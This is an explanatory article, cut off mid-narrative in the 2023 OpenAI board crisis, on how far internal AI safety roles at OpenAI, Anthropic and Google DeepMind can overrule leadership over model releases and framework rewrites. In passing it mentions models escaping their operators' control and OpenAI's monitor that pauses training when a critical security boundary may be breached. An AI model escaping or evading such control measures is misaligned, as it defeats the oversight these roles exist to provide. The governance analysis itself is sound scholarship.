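# Authority of internal AI safety roles when they conflict with company leadership

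## What internal safety roles are and what gives them authority

An internal safety role is a person, team, committee or board inside an artificial intelligence (AI) company whose job is to limit the risks of the company's models. These roles exist mainly at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The risks include models helping people with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and models escaping their operators' control. Depending on the role, the work may include testing models for dangerous abilities, advising on safeguards, or deciding whether to release a model.

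Internal safety roles often cause no friction with a company's leadership, meaning the chief executive and the executives who report to them. Conflict arises when the person in a safety role wants to wait and leadership wants to go ahead. The written rules then only partly determine who prevails.

### Five kinds of role

On paper, the most powerful internal safety role is that of a nonprofit board that controls a business. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held only 26% of the shares after the restructuring, but it appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. However, the two boards overlap heavily. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on the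 Foundation's board, and all but one of the Foundation's directors at the restructuring were to serve on both boards.

Boards can also hand safety to a committee of a few directors. OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and OpenAI (2024) listed Altman among the four directors leading it. Fortune (2024) noted that his membership could draw scrutiny. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Zico Kolter, by then the committee's chair, became a non-voting observer on the business's board, not a director. The OpenAI Foundation has since given the same observer status to a new committee member, Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

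An advisory group works at staff level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, recommends safeguards under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the company's safety framework. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, reviewing major contracts and checking whether the safety work gets enough resources. The officer shares the final judgement on the company's risk reports with the chief executive.

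Some internal safety roles are on research teams, such as OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). A research team may have no say over releases. It influences the company through its findings, and it needs people and chips to produce them.

No developer has all of these in strong form. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 20% on governance, while a hypothetical company that combined the best provisions of its peers would score 75%. Most companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic scored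 well, at 75%. OpenAI scored 90% for both its advisory group and its board committee. Stelling and colleagues warn that these documented commitments may not match practice.

### Why the roles come into conflict with leadership

The company gives something up whenever a safety role does its job. A delayed release gives rivals time, and a chip running safety experiments can't be used to train the next model or serve customers. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that work towards its safety goals sometimes requires sacrifices and may clash with the company's "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

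Investors add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. It argues that capital on that scale is a bet on speed. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The same article reports that Altman had told staff to cut back on what he called side quests.

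Executives who take the risks seriously can still come into conflict with safety leads. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company which pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. An executive who believes this can conclude that a month's delay would achieve nothing, and can say how long the delay would last and how much it would cost. The safety lead often has only incomplete evidence of danger and is asking for time to find out whether there is a problem.

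### Formal and real authority

The distinction that matters most for such disputes comes from the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), who in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In one of their examples, shareholders have formal power over a board but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

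Their model explains how one person can hold formal authority while another has real authority. A principal has the right to choose among projects, and an agent investigates them and proposes one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent wants. Otherwise she accepts the agent's proposal, because she expects some benefit from it and might choose worse by herself. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, despite having no formal authority.

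Suppose a company's written policy lets its safety lead block any release. The chief executive's staff run the tests and write the summary, which reaches her two days before launch. The chief executive also sets her budget and can dismiss her. Suppose she has a 20% chance of independently working out what the AI model can do in that time, while the executive's staff have a 90% chance of knowing. In the theoretical model, the staff effectively decide when they know and she doesn't, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of such cases. If a month and a larger team raised her chance to 70%, their share would fall to 27%, although her right to block the release would be the same.

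The calculation assumes that a safety lead, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, approves proposals because she expects them to do her some good. This assumption is doubtful. She could instead refuse every release until someone shows her that it is safe, in which case ignorance would favour delay. So it matters a great deal whether a model is released unless she objects or held until she signs. But even if her signature is required, the chief executive can cut her budget or replace her with someone who signs more readily.

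The same reasoning can favour people with no veto. An advisory group that knows far more than a busy chief executive may in effect decide, because the chief executive accepts what it recommends. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift control to a subordinate. But the chief executive can take back control just when following the recommendation would hurt. An adviser who expects this has less reason to look for problems, since in the model a subordinate benefits from effort only when the superior has no informed view of her own.

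### Who can take the authority away

Aghion and Tirole think a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law may give a subordinate in a company a right that the boss cannot cancel. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues instead that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. In this view, subordinates have only informal promises of authority, which last as long as the boss finds them worth keeping.

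For safety roles, the disagreement is about who can change the rule. A self-created role is one that a company chose to set up and can choose to alter or abolish. Baker and colleagues' description fits such a role well. Anthropic's policy shows how much can change. The company lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original version contained both the promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Revisions don't always weaken a policy, but they remain the company's choice. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the company's board, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

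External backing is support from a law, regulator, court or contract that leadership cannot change alone, and its strength varies. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Based on its reported revenue, OpenAI takes in that much in about thirteen minutes. OpenAI's restructuring, completed after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, is a more mixed case. Not For Private Gain, a group that criticized the original plan, interprets the outcome as giving the Foundation power to halt the release of a model.

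Outside bodies can also fail to use their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over the bank, but never used the strongest of them before it collapsed in 2023.

### Five questions to ask of any role

1. **Can the role say no?** A right to recommend is different from a right to stop. Before a rocket launch, in Rosenbacke and colleagues' example, controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket without anyone having to win an argument.

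2. **Can leadership remove its holder?** Dismissal is the obvious method. Leadership can also reorganise a team out of existence, or move its head to a narrower job, without firing anybody.

3. **Does it control enough staff and computing power?** A team that must ask the product side for chips can investigate only what the product side is willing to pay for. NASA, Rosenbacke and colleagues note, has safety-critical software checked by a separate team with its own managers and its own budget.

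4. **Does it get the facts in time?** Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report to arrive usually have to rubber-stamp it. A safety lead who sees test results two days before a launch is in much the same position.

5. **Who enforces its decision if leadership refuses?** Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a three-part test of accountability: someone can see what the company does, can demand reasons for it, and can impose consequences. Rost judged voluntary commitments by AI laboratories the weakest institutional design among six governance arrangements, though the ratings are one analyst's own.

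Strength in one source of authority does not make up for weakness in another. A veto is of little use to a safety officer who learns of the danger after the release, and company leadership may still be free to ignore a well-informed team with plenty of computing power.

### What the cases can and cannot show

The public evidence about these roles is skewed toward open conflict. A safety lead who resigns in protest makes the news, while one who privately persuades an executive to accept a two-week delay leaves no public trace. The known cases therefore undercount quiet successes and can't show how often safety leads succeed. They also miss some quiet failures, such as a lead who has stopped objecting after learning that it is useless.

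Counting the times a role stopped something would not fix this. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact", but they warn that many stops may mean either watchful supervisors or poor work earlier on. They would rather know how many decisions changed after being challenged. Developers seldom publish such figures.

If leadership already wanted a delay, the delay doesn't show whether the safety role could have forced one. When OpenAI slowed work on a model in August 2026, TNW noted that the company had not said who made the decision. The informative cases are those in which the safety role and leadership wanted different things and outsiders later learned what each had wanted. Few such cases exist, most come from OpenAI, and the participants often dispute what happened.

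The main episodes, with TNW's dates for the closure of OpenAI's teams up to February 2026, are these:

- **2023:** OpenAI announces the Superalignment team.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman.
- **May 2024:** OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team, and its board forms the Safety and Security Committee.
- **From 2024:** Reporters describe shortened safety tests at OpenAI.
- **October 2024:** OpenAI's AGI Readiness team comes to an end.
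- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes its restructuring.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team; Anthropic rewrites its safety framework.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI places safety and research under one executive, and its head of safety systems leaves.
- **7 August 2026:** OpenAI announces, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it cannot rule out critical capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra.
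- **August 2026:** The Financial Times reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July; TNW carries OpenAI's denial.
- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI discloses a two-week pause, its first over safety concerns according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

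## Who has the final say on a release under company safety frameworks

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, and the company's policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. Both companies publish the procedure that leads up to the decision.

### One release under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

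Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI most closely tracks three kinds of model ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm considerably more dangerous, and a model at the Critical level opens a new route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model counts as High for cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

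Staff first run automated evaluations on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, since refusals would hide what it can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The framework doesn't specify which team writes this report, and it sets no minimum time for running the tests or reading the results.

The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attempt by human experts to draw out the ability or an evaluation by an outside organisation. It considers test scores but isn't bound by them. This discretion gives it influence, because a model below High ordinarily needs no further safeguards. The group also approves the company's accounts of how each kind of harm could occur and decides, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model.

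If the hacking model is rated High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

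The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to go ahead with the release and may accept whatever risk remains. Under the framework, the advisory group (SAG) "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. Leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", which allows it to leave the group out altogether.

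The framework also requires a High model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, but leadership makes the final decision on whether the safeguards meet that standard. A chief executive who judges the remaining risk acceptable can therefore overrule the group without breaking the framework.

OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and may reappoint them. A member who opposes a launch could therefore lose their place within a year without being dismissed. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the role is expected to rotate. Leadership is also responsible for "resourcing the implementation of the Preparedness Framework", which includes money and staff.

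Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". But no clause requires leadership to tell the directors before a release that it has rejected the group's advice, or to wait for them to consider it. Directors who find out afterwards can order the company to withdraw the model, but they can't undo what people have already done with it.

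Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information, and may report a suspected breach. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for going ahead but doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation.

No later version had changed these clauses by September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to satisfy Californian and European law, refers to the same appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of release decisions. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023. The announcement behind that report, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring,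 alignment and security, but not who appoints the advisory group or who has the final say. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update.

### What the wording guarantees

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the framework clause by clause using affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to describe what an object lets its users do. A speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. Similarly, a policy clause may allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action, and only demands and refusals leave no choice. The paper considers how each clause affects the chief executive, the advisory group and the board committee. It also compares the risks OpenAI chose to evaluate with the 24 risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

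Coggins and colleagues found that the framework gives low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 categories. For the other three, it includes requests for some evaluations but no requirements. They also read it as encouraging the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allowing the chief executive to release more dangerous ones, especially if other developers do so.

The finding about the chief executive follows directly from the text. The finding that the framework demands nothing depends partly on the method. The researchers point out that the framework is materially only a PDF file, but by that reasoning no company's voluntary policy could demand anything. This is a fair warning about voluntary policies in general, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's is weaker than its rivals'. The claim about Medium capabilities is weaker still. It rests on OpenAI's decision to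 drop the labels "low" and "medium" because, the company said, those levels had played no part in its procedure. OpenAI had already released its o1 model after rating it Medium in two categories, so it would be more accurate to say that the framework "allows" such releases than that it "encourages" them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board's Safety and Security Committee when the company set it up. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, without Altman. Coggins and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in 2025 that the chief executive "currently" co-led it. Altman kept his seat on the full board, which is the body that would have to reverse his decision.

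### The same decision at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, rather than putting every release through a full procedure of its own. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the Risk Report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and have the final say on any development or release plans that depend on it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after approving the report.

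The officer therefore has more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group, because when two people must approve a plan, either can stop it. The officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, which matters when deciding whether a model has crossed a loosely worded threshold.

But the policy doesn't state who appoints the officer, how long the officer serves or who can remove them. It does provide for misconduct by the officer. Staff must be able to raise a breach with at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer must be able to reach a director. The policy has no similar protection for an officer who refuses to sign. If the chief executive can replace the officer, they can get around a refusal by appointing someone who will sign.

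According to AI Productivity, co-founder Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than a hired compliance manager can, but a founder is also part of the leadership that the role is supposed to restrain and has spent years building the company whose launch is at stake.

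Under the policy, the board and the trust do not routinely vote on a Risk Report. The policy requires their explicit approval when "marginal risk" plays a major part in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose it. Requiring their approval here is sensible, because companies in a race can always make this argument, and it grows more tempting as rivals become more careless. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument has played a major part. If the chief executive and the officer do, they can influence whether the board gets a vote.

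Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The framework doesn't require a board vote.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

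The commitment to pause in the original 2023 policy was based on a list that, according to GovAI, matched each capability level with the safeguards it required. In a dispute, an officer could use the list to check whether the required safeguards were ready. If they weren't, the company had already promised to pause.

Responsible scaling policies were meant as "forcing functions", according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author helped develop the idea for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If a company's own rules require a safeguard before it can train its next model, everyone who wants the model also wants the safeguard, and safety staff no longer have to win the argument for resources by themselves.

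Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Most of the stricter safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It gives the usual objection to pausing alone, that the least careful developers would then set the pace of AI development.

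Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, and it must match them. Neither covers the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which rivals are close behind and less careful. In that situation, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

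The revision kept the officer's signature but weakened the rule behind it. An officer who objects must now argue that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, taking rivals' behaviour into account, and the chief executive can disagree in good faith. The new arrangement has some merit because the Risk Reports must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. An officer can cite that acknowledgement in an argument, but it doesn't settle the matter as an unmet condition would.

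### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the decision to internal councils. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached one of the listed capability levels could be generally released only after a corporate governance body had found the case for its safety adequate. The company named three councils as examples but did not specify which would decide in a given case. Requiring a council's approval gives it more formal authority than asking for its recommendation, but its authority in practice depends on who sits on it and who can overrule it.

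The widest comparison, published by Stelling and colleagues in December 2025, covers twelve companies. For each score, they recorded their reasoning and the supporting passage from the company's policy. Across all criteria, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which would close a large part, though less than half, of the gap between the median and full marks.

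Anthropic scored far higher than the other eleven companies on executive risk officers. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail, and the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, received zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for internal audit, a separate team that checks whether the company followed its own procedure. Without such a team, a safety lead who suspects that a step was skipped has to make the accusation alone.

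Stelling and colleagues scored whether a policy documents a structure, not how good the structure is, so OpenAI could score 90% both for its board committee and for an advisory group that leadership can ignore. These scores are therefore a poor guide to who would win a dispute. Anthropic's scores are also based on its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

In many of the policies they read, they could not tell who had the final decision or a right of veto, and they found phrases such as "may consider" used for actions as serious as a pause in development. OpenAI's framework, at least, is clear about who decides.

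### Should a safety role have a veto?

OpenAI's framework gives no reason for the filibuster clause, but there are good reasons for it. A chief executive answers to the board for both a disaster and a year of lost progress, while a safety group with a veto would answer mainly for disasters. Hardly anyone would blame the group for a medical tool that arrived six months late, so it would have reason to refuse too often. It could also block a model without refusing it, by repeatedly asking for further evaluation, since the framework sets no limit on these requests.

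The clause that lets leadership launch a model without the advisory group also lets it withdraw one, and acting quickly can also be the cautious choice. If staff discovered on a Sunday that a released model was helping people to attack hospitals, nobody would want the chief executive to wait for a committee before withdrawing it.

Requiring a second signature prevents more dangerous releases but delays more safe ones. Suppose that one model in twenty is dangerous, and that a reviewer wrongly passes 20% of dangerous models and wrongly holds back 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, a single reviewer lets through 10 of the 50 dangerous ones and delays 95 of the 950 safe ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve a release, only 2 dangerous models get through, but about 180 safe ones are delayed. The second signature therefore adds roughly eleven delays for each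 dangerous release it prevents.

That trade-off might be a bad one for an ordinary product, but eleven delays of a few weeks seem minor when a model could contribute to thousands of deaths, which OpenAI counts as severe harm. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers judge independently. The second signature adds almost nothing if both reviewers rely on the same Capabilities Report and the tests behind it missed the danger, or if one reviewer owes their post to the other.

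The argument from accountability also has a gap. It works only if someone above the chief executive hears about an overruled objection in time to act, and OpenAI's framework doesn't ensure this. If the chief executive's superiors first learn of the decision from the launch announcement, they can still hold the chief executive accountable for the consequences, but it is too late for them to prevent the release.

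A veto could be temporary, though. A company could let its safety group hold a release until the board had ruled on the objection, with a deadline of perhaps a week and no vote for the chief executive. The deadline would prevent indefinite delay. The directors, who answer for the company as a whole, would take responsibility for going ahead, and the chief executive could still stop a model at once. Directors might still defer to management, because they know less about the technology and get much of their information from management, but they would hear the objection directly from the people who made it. For models at High or Critical, this seems better than either an absolute veto or the present arrangement, provided that leadership doesn't also choose the group's members, since it could then easily avoid objections by appointing people who seldom object.

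OpenAI has adopted a roughly similar rule for a narrower purpose. The monitoring system it described in August 2026 alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, and they don't have to persuade the chief executive first. No such rule applies to the decision to release a model.

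### Rules that the company can rewrite

A company could remove even a well-designed safety veto by amending the framework that grants it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation. Leadership then decides, and the board may reverse that decision, as with a release. In principle, a chief executive who disliked the group's finding on a model could change the threshold instead of overruling the group.

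Revising a framework can also remove a risk from a safety role's remit. The first version of OpenAI's framework covered persuasion, with a Critical threshold for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the April 2025 version no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The advisory group therefore lost a threshold that it could have cited against a release. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argued that OpenAI still had to do its part, even though the problem also needed a response from society.

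The subject has since returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four risk categories in the document that OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations, although the company calls its approach there exploratory. That document is somewhat harder to change quietly, because material updates go to the board's Safety and Security Committee for oversight and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days. The public may still learn of a change only after it has taken effect.

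Companies do need to revise these policies. Anthropic has twice adjusted its threshold for AI that automates AI research since the February rewrite, in April and July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Making the company keep a definition it knew to be wrong would not make anyone safer. Leaving a policy unchanged can also be a failing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version left the response to Critical capabilities unspecified. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But when it rated Astra Critical, two days before the release announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), it still linked to the April 2025 version.

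The problem is more about who must agree to a revision, and when, than about revision itself. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them unless it publishes the changes and the reasons for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish change logs, which help critics after a change is made but don't give a safety lead any way to prevent it.

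Anthropic requires more agreement than OpenAI does to change its framework. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The new text must be public by the day it takes effect. These steps did not prevent the company from giving up its unconditional promise to pause, and the directors may well have agreed with the reasons. Neither company has adopted a waiting period, which would address a different danger, that a company might change a rule to suit a particular launch. With a waiting period, a looser rule could apply only to models whose testing had not yet begun.

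The board is therefore the last body inside either company that can refuse a rewrite of the safety framework. If directors refuse one against the chief executive's wishes, they may have to enforce that decision, and their strongest means of doing so is to dismiss the chief executive.

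## Power to dismiss the chief executive: the OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night, it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. No court or regulator overturned the dismissal. A law firm later reviewed it and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion.

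Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded. Lawyers questioned most of the participants under oath in 2025, and a federal court in California heard live and recorded testimony in spring 2026. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board or whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

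The witnesses had personal interests. Altman was a defendant, and two of the former directors had lost their board seats in the affair. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified that his shares in the company were worth around $7 billion, CTech reported. Because he stood to lose money by damaging OpenAI, his criticism of Altman is more credible than the same criticism from a competitor.

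### A board with no duty to investors

In 2023, the OpenAI nonprofit controlled the business through a chain of companies. Microsoft and other investors in the business could receive profits up to a cap, but they had no vote on the nonprofit's directors. The directors had a duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity, and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. When they dismissed Altman, they cited their duty to the mission, writing that despite the company's "dramatic growth" their fundamental responsibility was still to the mission and to OpenAI's Charter, according to Maginative.

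Choosing and judging the chief executive is one of the main jobs of a nonprofit board. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI's bylaws also allowed a majority of directors to remove another director in writing, without a meeting or warning.

Leadership could not dismiss the directors or cut their budget. But the directors depended on leadership to tell them what the company was doing, and on the company's employees to keep working after an unpopular decision.

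### How four directors came to be a majority

The board had six members in November 2023:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive;
- Greg Brockman, the board's chair and the company's president;
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist;
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora;
- Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur;
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

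On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document that ended Altman's employment, according to Field in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The document also named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so four votes would not have been enough to remove Altman. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had since left, leaving six. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until most of the directors were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

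The directors had spent much of 2023 arguing over who should fill the board's empty seats. They considered four AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding one of them and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead (Heath, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). Two more directors loyal to Altman would have left his four opponents without a majority.

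Altman had also tried to remove a sitting director. In April 2023 he wrote to the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora sold a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner objected that the directors had already agreed on a different test, which disqualified only directors closely involved with a company training rival models. She came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo, since he had begun to supervise the company more actively after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022. Toner also testified that Altman proposed donating several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Hurd, a former congressman he expected to return to the board. Three directors called it inappropriate, and Altman didn't make the donation.

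These are Toner's interpretations of Altman's motives, and a chief executive may have honest reasons for wanting business experience on a board. But the seats mattered because OpenAI's directors, including Altman, chose their own successors, so he could influence whether the board would ever have a majority willing to dismiss him.

### Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that the dismissal began with a conversation in which Sutskever told her of serious concerns about Altman. Earlier, Sutskever had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board over an article she published in October 2023. As he remembered it, the article criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, and he thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director.

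D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner then asked Sutskever for supporting evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

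Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. She had raised her complaints with Altman more than a year earlier. Field reports that in a document dated 30 September 2022, she wrote that constant panic about projects and people was generating "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly.

Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he had checked little of this. The memo repeated a story about Altman's departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator that Murati had heard from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to Jason Kwon, the company lawyer central to one of the most serious allegations, because it "didn't occur to" him. He had fully believed Murati. His memo did suggest that the directors talk to several other employees, but he didn't know whether they had. He told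 the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

### From the dismissal to Altman's return

Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed. They announced it publicly within minutes. Their statement said a "deliberative review process" had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its ability to do its job. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* quoted the statement, which gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president that day. Three senior researchers resigned after him. Microsoft had received little notice of the dismissal.

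By Saturday, investors were working to bring Altman back. The directors discussed reinstating him and, according to press reports at the time, agreed in principle to resign, but the deadline passed without a deal. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday he and other directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors being much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

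At one meeting, OpenAI's executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. The executives also argued that the company would be destroyed without Altman, which would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine an extreme situation in which she would be right, but he did not think this was one.

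On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to the company's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire both men. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, two days after they had appointed her. They also issued a statement standing by their decision to dismiss Altman. Murati told Nadella that she would not sign it.

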